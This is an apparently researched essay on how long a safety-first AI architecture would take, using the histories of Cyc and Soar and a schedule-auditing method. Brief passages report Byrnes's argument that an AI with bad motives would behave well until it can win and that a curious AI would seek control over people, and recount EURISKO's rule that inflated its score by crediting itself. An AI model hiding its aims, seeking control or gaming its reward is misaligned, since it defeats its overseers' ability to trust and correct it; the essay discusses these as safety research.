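# Long-running symbolic AI projects and how long a safety-first AI architecture would take

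## Safety-first architectures and the question of when they would be finished

A safety-first architecture is a design for an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system that its builders will build only if they can make it understandable or provably safe from the start. Companies already produce powerful AI by a faster method, so anyone who proposes a safety-first architecture has to say roughly how long it would take. Nobody has finished such a system yet, so there is no completed example to base an estimate on.

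The closest evidence on how long a safety-first architecture would take comes from long projects that tried to build general intelligence by explicit design: Cyc (begun in 1984), Soar (early 1980s), ACT-R (grew out of work in the 1970s) and OpenCog (2008). Three other efforts put safety first: research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded in 2000 under another name), the UK's Safeguarded AI programme (2024) and a 2024 proposal called constructability.

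### Designing a system and training one

Dario Amodei (2025) contrasts current AI with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, whereas current AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, whose products are neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose the network's general layout, the data and the training method, but a training program sets the parameters, adjusting them repeatedly so that the outputs score better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to look inside neural networks, that people specify how such models learn but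 not what they learn.

Researchers therefore have to find out after training what the network contains. This work, called interpretability, has made progress. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features" (combinations of neurons that match an idea a person can recognise) in one mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion or more. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still described a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the practical consequence: mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

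When engineers design a system, they decide what each part is for and how the parts connect before they build the whole. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that this is the only sensible order. He calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it treats the AI as given. He compares safety researchers to people told to make an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. His alternative, well-founded AI, is built from components that people understand, combined in ways that people understand, so that engineers can analyse the whole system as they analyse an aircraft or a nuclear power plant.

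Russell says that builders who did this properly would not need to test the result. That seems too strong, because a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In the same talk, he grants that "safe" is too general to define, and proposes that developers instead prove that their systems will not cross certain clear red lines, such as copying themselves without permission. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, likewise argue that mathematical guarantees may rely on a formal definition of safety that is too narrow and leaves out some catastrophes.

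### The case for working out motivations first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has given one of the more detailed arguments for doing safety work before capability work. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and in particular about AGI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), his argument starts with the reward function, a piece of the system's source code that scores what happens. The system would learn to plan for high scores, and programmers can write any reward function they like. If they write the wrong one, Byrnes expects an AGI that is indifferent to whether people live or die, and he says that no one yet knows what the right one is.

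He does not expect a system to develop good motives just by getting smarter. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards. If its reward is always zero, it makes random moves forever and never develops any motives. Picking a motive that sounds harmless is not enough either. A system driven by curiosity would have a reason to gain control over the people around it, in case they did not give it enough novelty.

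Byrnes would like researchers to settle an AGI's motivations before they settle the details of how it learns. His argument depends on how quickly a new kind of learning algorithm could become dangerous. He thinks such an algorithm would attract little notice until it worked very well, and that the chips and software to run it at scale already exist. There might then be a couple of years between general notice and serious danger, or no time at all. If so, researchers who discover how to make an AGI learn before asking what it should want will probably run out of time.

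One objection to a safety-first plan is that AI develops gradually, so people will see small problems and fix them before large ones appear. Byrnes answers that a capable system with bad motives has every reason to behave well until it can win, so the danger can grow without causing more visible problems. Another objection is that nobody can design motives for a machine that hasn't been invented. Byrnes answers that researchers already know the broad class of algorithm well enough to begin. He may be right, but he also says the central problem is unsolved, so nobody knows how long a plan that starts with it would take.

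Could developers skip all this and inspect the trained system instead? Byrnes favours interpretability research but gives four reasons not to rely on it:

- Some learned knowledge may resist description, like the thousands of small habits of a charismatic salesperson.
- Careful study of one entry in the system's model of the world does not scale to millions of entries.
- The system would keep learning as it ran, so any analysis would go out of date.
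- A firm that kept pausing its system for analysis would lose to a careless competitor.

The last of these also counts against safety-first design. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually performance. Their deliberately absurd example is a plan to build only 2010-level AI, which cannot cause a catastrophe. The plan fails because too many people would refuse to follow it. Years of delay are also a safety tax. Amodei's April 2025 essay suggests one deadline. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, though he feared AI might advance faster than that. If he is right, a design project that needs thirty years will be competing with trained systems that people can inspect.

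Byrnes and Russell also differ on how much of the system people should design. In Byrnes's proposal, people would design the motives, but the system would still learn its own model of the world, which no one would label. Russell wants people to be able to analyse the entire structure. The older projects in the comparison are closer to Russell's approach.

### Symbolic AI and a rule that fires

Symbolic AI represents knowledge and reasoning as explicit symbols and rules that people can read. It was the main tradition in the field for several decades before neural networks overtook it. Some of its researchers built cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories, learning methods and decision steps meant to support many kinds of thinking. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the arrangement those two systems share. A working memory holds the current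 situation and goals, and a procedural memory holds rules. Each rule has conditions that test working memory and actions that change it. The system selects one action, applies it, and checks working memory again. An agent can learn new facts and rules, but learning cannot alter the modules or the connections between them.

*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) builds a teaching example of the cycle in both Soar and ACT-R. The example is an agent with two yes-or-no entries in working memory, "hungry" and "thirsty". It eats if it is hungry and drinks if it is thirsty. If both are true, it eats first.

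Suppose "hungry" and "thirsty" are both yes. The conditions for eating and for drinking both match, so the agent follows the priority and eats. This changes "hungry" to no and leaves "thirsty" at yes. On the next cycle only the drinking conditions match, so the agent drinks, and "thirsty" becomes no. The agent then has nothing left to do and halts.

A reader can check this program completely. Its two yes-or-no entries give four possible situations. Every action turns one yes into a no, and none turns a no back into a yes, so the agent must halt after at most two actions wherever it starts. Reading the rules is enough to prove this for all possible behaviour, but nobody can produce such a proof for a large neural network by reading its parameters.

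The method gets harder quickly, because thirty yes-or-no entries allow more than a billion situations. Researchers then turn to formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Ganeriwala and colleagues translated the hunger model and two other toy models by hand into the input language of nuXmv, a program for such checks, but did not run the automated verification. They found the translation tedious and error-prone even for these small models, and they left out Soar's way of learning new rules and the random element in ACT-R's memory. They describe earlier work that went further on ACT-R, in which Langenfeld and colleagues developed a translation that lets a computer search a model for defects such as deadlocks.

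Readable rules do not guarantee good behaviour either. One of the toy models solves a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, using a handful of rules for filling, pouring and emptying. Anyone can read these rules, but the ACT-R version has no lookahead, so it can get stuck in a loop and never finish.

### How far the comparison holds

These projects resemble a safety-first architecture in the ways that most affect how long the work takes. People specified the parts and wrote much of the knowledge by hand, which is slow. The aims were broad, so one useful application was not enough to complete the work. Several of the projects have also lasted long enough for outsiders to compare early promises with later results.

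The largest weakness is that most of these projects did not aim at safety. Laird says that the developers of Soar wanted general AI agents, while those of ACT-R wanted to model human behaviour. The second goal can conflict with good engineering. Another of the toy models reproduces the "fan effect", the finding that people take longer to recall a fact about something the more facts they have learned about it. An ACT-R modeller counts that delay as a success, but few people would want it in a system that runs a power grid.

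Both architectures are also less transparent than the label "symbolic" suggests. They keep numerical records, such as how recently and how often the agent used a memory. These records influence what the agent recalls, but its own rules cannot access them.

It is not clear which way all this biases a forecast. A safety-first team might take longer because it has to write specifications and prove properties of its system, which the older projects mostly did not do. But it might finish sooner if it accepts a narrower system or uses modern AI to write the parts. The older projects' record is a starting point, and the three safety-first efforts give some idea of how it needs to be adjusted.

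### Auditing a schedule

A long project can appear to be on schedule if its managers are free to change the plan. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, studied this in large computer projects, where "rebaselining" means replacing a project's cost, schedule and performance goals. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) estimated from a sample of 180 projects that agencies had rebaselined about 48 percent of the government's major ones, and about half of those at least twice. Managers most often cited changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55 percent), and then changes in funding (44 percent). There can be good reasons for a new baseline, but it can also hide a delay. GAO had earlier found that rebaselining a defence programme reset its measured cost growth to zero, and Congress responded by requiring reports against the original baseline as well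 as the current one.

Research on general intelligence is much less orderly than government procurement, and most of its projects never had a formal baseline. The remedy still carries over. GAO's *Best Practice 10*, part of its guidance on schedules, warns that without controlled and documented changes nobody can accurately measure performance against the original plan. For each of the seven cases the questions are these:

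1. Who stated a target, and when?
2. What was the target date?
3. What was the completion criterion, the observable result that would show the work was finished?
4. What had happened by that date?
5. Did the criterion change later?
6. Who was paying?

A statement a project's leaders made at the time is better evidence than a later recollection. If they attached a condition, such as a level of funding, it should be recorded with the date. The question about money is there because a new funder often wants a different product.

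Answers to the question of when a project would be finished can point to three situations. The project may have missed a target date. Its slippage is then the time from that date until it met the target, or until the present if it never did. The project may instead have a goal that never had a date, in which case it cannot be late. Or its leaders may have pivoted, meaning that they changed the goal, method or customers and the earlier schedule no longer applies.

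An invented project, Alder, shows all three. In 1990 its founder tells a government agency that by 2000 Alder will read any newspaper story and answer questions about it as well as a twelve-year-old. The agency stops paying in 1997, and an insurance company takes over. The founder promises the company that a program for finding contradictions in contracts will be ready by 2001. The program ships in 2002. In 2005 the founder tells an interviewer that human-level reading remains the ultimate aim.

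| Question | Newspaper reading | Contract checking | "Ultimate aim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stated it, and when | Founder, 1990 | Founder, 1997 | Founder, 2005 |
| Target date | 2000 | 2001 | None |
| Completion criterion | Answers as well as a twelve-year-old | Working program delivered to the insurer | None stated |
| Result by the date | Not met; work had stopped | Not met; delivered in 2002 | Not applicable |
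| Later change | Replaced in 1997 | None | None |
| Who was paying | Government agency | Insurance company | Insurance company |
| Finding | Goal replaced | Missed date, one year's slippage | Goal without a date |

In 2002, Alder was one year behind the plan it had at the time. A critic in 2026 could count from 2000 and call it 26 years late. Neither figure helps much in estimating how long it takes to build a machine that reads. Alder's staff worked on that problem for seven years without solving it, so it takes more than seven years at that level of effort, and the record gives no upper limit.

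## Cyc: encoding common sense by hand, 1984 to the present

Cyc is a store of everyday knowledge that people have been writing out by hand, in a formal language, since 1984. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start it and worked on it until his death in August 2023. He wanted to give a machine enough common sense that it could learn everything else by reading, and then do its own research. That has not happened, although the staff have entered about 30 million statements. The work has taken roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

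Lenat made many forecasts with dates, often in print, so the early schedule is unusually easy to check. His company, Cycorp, published little after 1995. The fullest account of the later years is Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an essay that Liu presents as an obituary. Its figures come from four decades of papers, talks and news stories, and most originally came from Lenat or his staff. Nobody has audited them, but Cycorp had no reason to make itself look worse than it was. The essay's judgments need more caution, because Liu mocks Lenat at length, guesses at his motives and repeats gossip from former employees that Liu admits is unverified.

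### Why Lenat turned to common sense

Lenat took on such laborious work because of his experience with two earlier programs. For his 1976 doctorate he wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, and gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new concepts. Liu recounts that AM arrived at the prime numbers and a famous conjecture about them, then got stuck on trivia. Lenat concluded that each rule of thumb could lead to only a limited number of discoveries.

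Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also write new rules of thumb. It helped him win a wargame tournament in 1981 with a very unusual fleet, though he credited himself with 60 percent of the win. One of the rules it wrote earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO found something valuable. Although Lenat could inspect every rule, he had to watch this one run to understand what it was doing. Like his previous program, EURISKO eventually stopped finding anything new.

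He decided that people do not run dry in this way because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of everyday knowledge. The commercial expert systems of the time, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem, seemed to lack this knowledge too. An account quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* describes one that approved a car loan for an eighteen-year-old who claimed twenty years of job experience. Nobody had written a rule against that, and the program had no general knowledge to derive one from. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 paper that Lenat co-wrote, gives examples of such knowledge: wet metal may rust, and inanimate objects don't get diseases.

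### How Cyc works

The basic idea is an old one. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes it as writing down knowledge in statements of logic and then finding ways to piece them together, which Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. Cyc's staff call each statement an assertion and write it in a language called CycL. Two simplified assertions look like this:

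`(isa Socrates Human)`

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

The upper line puts Socrates in the class of humans. The lower line makes everything in that class mortal, with `?X` as a blank to fill in. If a user asks whether Socrates is mortal, the program searches for a rule that concludes that something is mortal, puts Socrates in the blank, and uses the upper line to establish that he is human. Cyc is relevant to a safety-first architecture because the program can print both assertions along with its answer, so a person can check each step.

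Most everyday knowledge has exceptions. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) lists some typical assertions: nobody eats while asleep; other people's noses are normally visible and their hearts are not; half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The assertion about noses fails in the dark, and the one about hearts fails in an operating theatre. Most assertions therefore hold only by default. The program compares the arguments for and against a conclusion, and a more specific argument can override a general one.

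The staff also file assertions in contexts called microtheories, which group statements that share assumptions, such as adequate light. An assertion about vampires can then be true in a horror story without contradicting assertions about biology. Lenat had tried attaching a numerical certainty to each assertion, but dropped the scheme because nobody knew the real numbers. It had become unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

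Contexts keep contradictory statements apart, but they add to the labour. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and some were fifty levels down in the hierarchy. Liu quotes a 2010 study by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, which found that even a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one.

Cyc also had to reason quickly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Douglas Lenat distinguished this problem from the question of how a machine can draw conclusions at all, which logicians had answered long before. CycL can express statements about beliefs and about other statements, and no program can derive everything that follows from a large body of knowledge in so rich a language. The developers accepted that Cyc would miss some valid conclusions and wrote specialised inference engines, each fast at one kind of reasoning. One might deal only with categories that exclude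 each other, for example. The engines post partial results to a shared workspace, where other engines can use them.

Cyc had two such engines in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 the developers had noticed that the most general engine was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and in 2010 they switched that engine off for good. Having so many engines weakens the safety comparison somewhat. A person can follow any single derivation, but predicting which conclusions Cyc would reach or miss requires understanding a thousand interacting programs.

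Lenat planned for people to write assertions only until Cyc knew enough to interpret ordinary text, after which it would learn mostly by reading. He compared this to priming a pump. In his 1995 article, he argued that Cyc needed this knowledge before it could learn by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who is meant. He thought machine learning had the same difficulty, because a system can only learn things close to what it already knows. The schedule therefore depended on how much knowledge Cyc would need before it could learn mostly by reading.

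### The 1985 plan

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out a ten-year plan based on a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They thought its articles fell into about 400 types. A small group of researchers would encode one article of each type by 1988, together with the common sense a reader needs to understand it. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained staff would encode the rest, about 30,000 articles, between 1988 and 1993. They would work mainly by copying and editing existing entries. To add the alloy Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change what was different. Commercial products would follow in the mid to late 1990s.

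The paper illustrates the work with a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel. The team recorded the stated facts, such as coke's colour and carbon content, and then what the writer had taken for granted: that a fuel is typically used up when it releases its energy, and that companies run an industrial process because its products are worth more than its inputs. Another example has only two sentences, which report that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To reproduce this inference, the team wrote down that the doings of famous people are widely publicised and that enemies take an interest in each other. They then asked why people pass on news, which led them to draw a hierarchy of human goals.

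For the main phase, Lenat and colleagues assumed that each person would enter one paragraph a day, a rate they called conservative. Most of the 30,000 articles were one paragraph long, so they estimated about 150 person-years, which implies about 200 working days a year. This estimate covers only the staff who would enter most of the articles. It excludes the researchers' own work on the first 400 articles and half of the common sense, which would go much more slowly. Liu applies the 150 person-years to both phases, which makes the plan look slightly more optimistic than it was.

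The estimate assumed that the work would quickly get easier. In autumn 1985 the average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand, an improvement of well over a hundredfold. They also wrote that it would be time to rethink the entire project if examples of all 400 types were not within reach after a few years.

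By 1990 the Cyc team had given up the encyclopedia as a target, having decided that the valuable knowledge was what encyclopedias leave out because everyone already knows it. Since the team abandoned that goal deliberately, it would be unfair to call the 30,000 articles 33 years late. The team kept its larger aim of building a system that could learn by reading.

Documents from the time do not support the common account that, before Cyc began, leading AI researchers put the job at a much larger 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. The account in Afflictor, itself written later, says that by 1983 Lenat had consulted Marvin Minsky of MIT and Alan Kay of Apple and arrived at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. At Cyc's later average of $100,000 per person-year, that is some hundreds of person-years. The 1985 plan gives 150 person-years plus an unstated amount. In 1986 Lenat did estimate that Cyc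 would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. This forecast was about the right size, but the project was already two years old. The pre-1984 version looks like a later recollection, and a forecaster should not treat it as a successful prediction made at the outset.

### The learning that was due in 1995

In September 1990, Lenat and Guha argued in *CYC*, a midterm report, that the project might conclude after five more years. Liu extracts the numbers behind this hope from the project's publications of 1989 and 1990. The team counted about a million assertions, which they thought amounted to 0.1 percent of common sense. They believed that Cyc needed 10 to 50 percent before it could learn by reading, and expected it to reach that level by 1995. They wrote that by about 2000 nobody would even think of having a computer without Cyc on it.

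If five years had produced 0.1 percent, reaching even 10 percent in the next five meant making the collection a hundred times larger, which should have worried the team. At the same speed of entry per person, that would have taken a staff of about 3,000 instead of 30. Reaching 50 percent meant making the collection 500 times larger. The only alternative was for Cyc to add most of the knowledge itself, and by the team's own theory it could not do that until it had reached the threshold.

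Lenat later recalled that a single rule took about 80 minutes in those years, including the time to get it from someone and test it. At that pace, a million rules would take about 670 person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. The 1995 article gives the total effort as only "a person-century" for about a million hand-made assertions, or 12 minutes each. Both figures can be right if most assertions were much simpler than a typical rule, and many were, such as "surgeons are doctors". Even at 12 minutes each, writing 100 million assertions, or ten percent of common sense on the 1990 scale, would have taken 10,000 person-years.

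The count was roughly the same by 1995, when Lenat reported about a million assertions using about 100,000 concepts. Around 1990 the team had found that the original language was awkward for ordinary statements, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or anything about what one party believes another wants. They moved to a more expressive language and, according to Liu, re-entered the knowledge by hand. Such setbacks are a normal risk in research, but the schedule had not allowed time for them.

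Lenat objected to judging Cyc by its size. He pointed out that Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and that a thousand assertions like "masons are builders", plus one general assertion that two professions are unrelated unless one is a special case of the other, could replace a million like "doctors are rarely plumbers". He called the exact count a red herring. That is a fair point, and Cyc may well have improved between 1990 and 1995 without growing. But it also undermines the forecasts of when Cyc would start to learn, because he and his colleagues had based them on the count.

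In the same article he wrote that Cyc was moving towards the point where it could support language understanding and learning, and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high. He now described the original aim as a million hand-written assertions, which would be enough for learning to begin in the mid-1990s. The million existed and the learning had not begun. Over the years the amount that counted as enough moved in both directions:

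| Date of statement | How much knowledge would be enough | Cyc's size at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 10 to 50 percent of common sense (100 to 500 million assertions on the scale then in use) | 1 million |
| 1991 | 10 million facts, after which reading would be the easier way to add more | About 1 million |
| 1995, recalling the original aim | 1 million assertions | 1 million |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions, to match a typical person | 1.5 million |
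| 2015 | 95 percent of the necessary knowledge already entered | 15 million |

Lenat could count what his staff had entered, but he seems to have had no independent way to measure how much knowledge Cyc needed.

### From 2001 to "the doneness of Cyc"

In the late 1990s, journalists reported that Lenat's effort might produce a generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025. In 2001 and 2002, according to magazine interviews cited by Liu, Lenat predicted that Cyc would gain 10 million assertions in 2002 and reach 100 million by 2007. He expected it to have learned everything humanity knows by 2011, after which it would have to run experiments to learn more.

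These dates depended on help from internet users. Lenat expected thousands or even millions of them to contribute, and Cycorp released a free subset of Cyc called OpenCyc to attract them. Liu found no evidence that many did. The main attempt at crowdsourcing was an online game from 2005 in which players judged whether statements were true. Cycorp stopped updating OpenCyc in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people were mistaking it for all of Cyc. Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015 and 30 million in 2022. Its size has doubled about every six years, and Liu calculates that at this rate it would reach 100 million in 2032, 25 years late.

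Lenat was more cautious in 2005, when he told a journalist that a greatly expanded Cyc might one day underlie countless programs, but that this could easily take another two decades. It had not happened by 2025.

In 2016 Lenat announced that the work was more or less complete. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quotes him on "the doneness of Cyc". He meant that most of what remained to add belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology, and that a new company called Lucid could now sell the system. His claim had some basis, since one goal of the 1985 plan was a language and set of basic categories that would stop changing as people added knowledge, and by 2015 he could say that the top-level categories had been stable for years. But the completion criterion had changed since 1990, from a system that could learn by itself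 to a general collection of knowledge good enough to build products on. By the older criterion, Cyc had missed its 1995 date and was 30 years late when Liu wrote.

### What the effort bought

The total of 2,000 person-years is about 13 times the 150 in the 1985 plan, although that plan covered a narrower task. In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 1,000 person-years and probably 2,000, which is almost exactly what it used. He also thought it would need at least 250,000 rules. By 2017 it had about 24 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times as many. Even if most of these were simpler than the rules he had in mind, the staff entered far more than he thought necessary. But the assumption that this much knowledge would produce a system that could learn unaided was wrong.

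His theory also predicted that each new assertion would be much cheaper than the last, because existing knowledge would make it easier to add more. The overall average is a little under $7 per assertion. Liu finds a cost of about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015, and considers the possibility that this fall is the predicted effect. But most of the later additions were probably business facts for particular customers, which are easier to write down than common sense. On a government contract between 2004 and 2008, a lightly trained intelligence analyst could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, such as when a particular group was founded. Many industries also achieve about a sevenfold saving over three decades through practice alone, so the fall in cost is weak evidence for the theory.

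### Who paid, and for what

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American technology companies, funded Cyc's first decade. According to Stanford Magazine, the companies launched MCC in 1982 because they feared that Japanese firms would take over the computer market. Members such as Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard had plenty of cash for long-term research. Lenat moved to MCC's offices in Austin in 1984 and hired several dozen people, which he could not have done at any university. As MCC wound down at the end of 1994, the group became Cycorp.

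From 1996 Cycorp relied on contracts. About half of its revenue came from US government agencies, especially after the attacks of September 2001. One surveillance programme, Total Information Awareness, paid $9.8 million in 2003 for a prototype database and a way of spotting calling patterns among possible terrorists. That year Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid about $700,000 towards a tutoring program. By 2002 Cyc had cost $60 million, of which $25 million was military money. That is 42 percent, which Liu rounds up to half. According to Liu, the company's income has been entirely commercial since 2016.

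This arrangement kept Cyc going. Lenat said in 2005 that Cycorp was profitable, free of debt and owned by its employees. But customers wanted searchable databases, and in the same interview he admitted that "we have had to tack with the funding winds". He thought maybe 50 percent of the money pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

Lenat's estimate lowers the amount of effort to count when using Cyc as a yardstick. If the 1995 figure of a person-century is right, about 1,900 of the 2,000 person-years came after the project left MCC. Subtracting half of those leaves roughly 1,000 person-years of work towards general intelligence. This correction is rough because Lenat was speaking in 2005 about money rather than labour, and the useful share may have been lower once the company became fully commercial.

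### Applications and outside evaluation

It is hard to find out how well Cyc works. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. They could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialised subjects such as medical records. There were few published examples of its common-sense reasoning. A year later Davis wrote that the AI community regarded Cyc as a very elaborate failure, and that even specialists in knowledge representation more or less agreed. He suggested that Cycorp design its own test and show Cyc doing well on it. Cycorp does not appear to have done so, and Liu found no results on public benchmarks either.

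Only two of the applications that Liu could confirm have detailed public descriptions. The Terrorism Knowledge Base (2004 to 2008) held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. The other helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find heart patients who met the conditions for a study. Both tools were useful, but they relied on the user to settle what a question meant. The user typed the question in English, Cyc offered fragments of a formal query, and the user picked the right ones. Cyc then ran the query and showed its reasoning.

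According to a 2003 press story, Cyc raised the possibility of anthrax in the mail six months before it happened. In another of its scenarios, mentioned in the same story, a thousand dolphins trained by al-Qaeda carried explosives to the Hoover Dam. Without a list of everything Cyc proposed, the anthrax prediction is weak evidence of how good its judgement was.

The evidence about reading matters more, because reading was the goal of the whole plan. In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc could parse about 75 percent of the sentences in the news stories in a typical issue of *USA Today*, and could translate most of those into CycL if it had all the names. In 2006, another Cycorp team used Cyc to check facts that a program had collected from text. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct. The two tasks are too different to show a trend, but at 50 percent accuracy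 a person still has to check every sentence.

Liu searched the literature for examples of English that Cyc had turned into CycL and found four. One of them, "A girl is on a white lounge chair", comes from Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt's account of his 1994 visit to the project. None of the four contains an idiom, a metaphor or a difficult pronoun. Liu concludes that much of what people say cannot be put into a language like CycL. Four examples from a secretive company are not enough to establish this, though it may be true.

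Former employees have also written anonymously about Cyc in online discussions. One believed that simpler software could have given some customers most of the benefit, and that programmers often hand-coded answers that Lenat thought Cyc had derived from general principles. Only Cycorp's records could confirm this account, but if true, it would help explain why the applications did not bring general intelligence any closer.

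### The case for Cyc, and where it stands

In 2019 Lenat gave a better answer to the charge that Cyc's common-sense knowledge went unused. He said that the Cleveland project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, 0.5 percent of the total, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had been there already. These are his own figures, and they do not show whether ordinary medical software could have answered the same questions without that knowledge.

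He also argued that customers can trust Cyc more readily because they can see why it gives an answer. MIT Technology Review describes how the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It found on an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. An investigator can judge whether that reasoning is sound.

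Lenat developed this argument in his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, when language models such as ChatGPT had become popular. They argued that a trustworthy AI must be able to reason in explicit steps from knowledge people can inspect, and that Cyc had shown how. Marcus had not really changed his mind since 2015, when his complaint was about missing evidence. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was a serious effort and that he was eager to see what came of it. Lenat hoped for a hybrid in which each kind of system made up for the other's weaknesses, as Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* also reports.

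The paper named the understanding of ordinary language as the remaining obstacle and conceded that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better at it than Cyc. Lenat now hoped that such models could translate English into CycL. He had spent decades on hand-written knowledge because he thought nothing else could make reading possible, and in 1995 he had written that statistics could not settle what "they" means in the sentence about the police and the demonstrators. Language models that learned from text, a method he had always rejected, now handle such sentences routinely.

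The argument about trust still holds, but a hybrid would be only as reliable as its translations. If a language model misreads a sentence, Cyc can reason correctly from a wrong premise. Cycorp's safeguard in 2023 was still to have a person check every assertion, including whether it was in the right context.

Cycorp was still advertising its technology in 2025. Liu wrote to the company to ask who was in charge, how large Cyc had become and whether anyone had tried it on standard tests, but received no reply. In October 2025, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues argued for a new effort in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. The more than thirty researchers include Michael Witbrock, who held a senior position at Cycorp for years. They describe a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource, of the kind Cyc set out to be in 1984, as a goal the field still has.

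## Soar: a general architecture without a finishing date

Soar's founders began with the mechanisms that use knowledge, while Cyc's staff spent most of their effort writing knowledge down. The founders wanted to find the part of a mind that stays the same whether it is solving a puzzle or flying an aircraft, build that part once, and leave the rest to programmers and to the system's own learning. Allen Newell, who had co-written the first running AI program in 1956, started the project at Carnegie Mellon University with two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. The first version ran in mid-1982, and Laird still works on its successors. The founders' goal was as ambitious as Lenat's, but they did not say when they would reach it.

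### How Soar makes a decision and remembers it

An operator is anything Soar can choose to do, such as sliding a tile, adding two numbers or searching its own memory. A conventional rule-based program picks one rule and carries it out. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that Soar uses separate rules to propose, evaluate and apply an operator. All the proposal and evaluation rules that match the situation fire together, and a fixed decision procedure then picks one operator.

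The eight puzzle, a standard exercise in the project's early papers, shows the cycle at work. Eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three board, and the player slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square. This board is one move from the goal:

```
Now        Goal
1 2 3      1 2 3
8 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

1. Soar proposes operators. One rule matches every tile next to the empty square, so it fires three times and proposes moving 5, 6 or 7.
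2. Soar tries to choose. Suppose the programmer has written no rules for judging moves. The decision procedure has three candidates and no reason to prefer any of them, which Soar's developers call an impasse.
3. Soar creates a subgoal, which is to break the tie. It tries each move on an imagined copy of the board. Moving 6 puts a tile in its proper place, while moving 5 or 7 takes one out of place, so Soar records a preference for moving 6.
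4. Soar selects that move and applies it. The board now matches the goal.
5. Soar stores the result of the subgoal as a new rule. It traces back to find which facts about the original board the answer depended on, and these become the rule's conditions. Roughly, the new rule prefers a move that puts a tile in its proper place.

The last step is called chunking. The new rule omits tile 6 and everything else that played no part in the reasoning, so it can also apply to other boards. When Soar next faces a similar choice, the rule fires and there is no impasse. Soar also creates a subgoal when it has nothing to propose, or when it has chosen an operator that no rule can carry out directly, such as cleaning a room. Subgoals can have subgoals of their own.

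The founders measured the effect of chunking in their main early paper, *Soar* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987). Soar examined 20 positions to solve one eight puzzle with learning off and 15 with learning on, because rules from the early moves helped with the later ones. On a second attempt with learning on, it needed 10. Practice on a different eight puzzle reduced the original 20 to 16. On a more realistic task, configuring a computer order, learning cut the number of decisions from 1,731 to 485, and repeating the order took 7.

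The last figure mostly shows that Soar could remember an answer. In a broader test on fifteen configuration tasks, rules learned on one task helped little with the others during the first round of learning. Some of these rules were too general and misdirected later searches.

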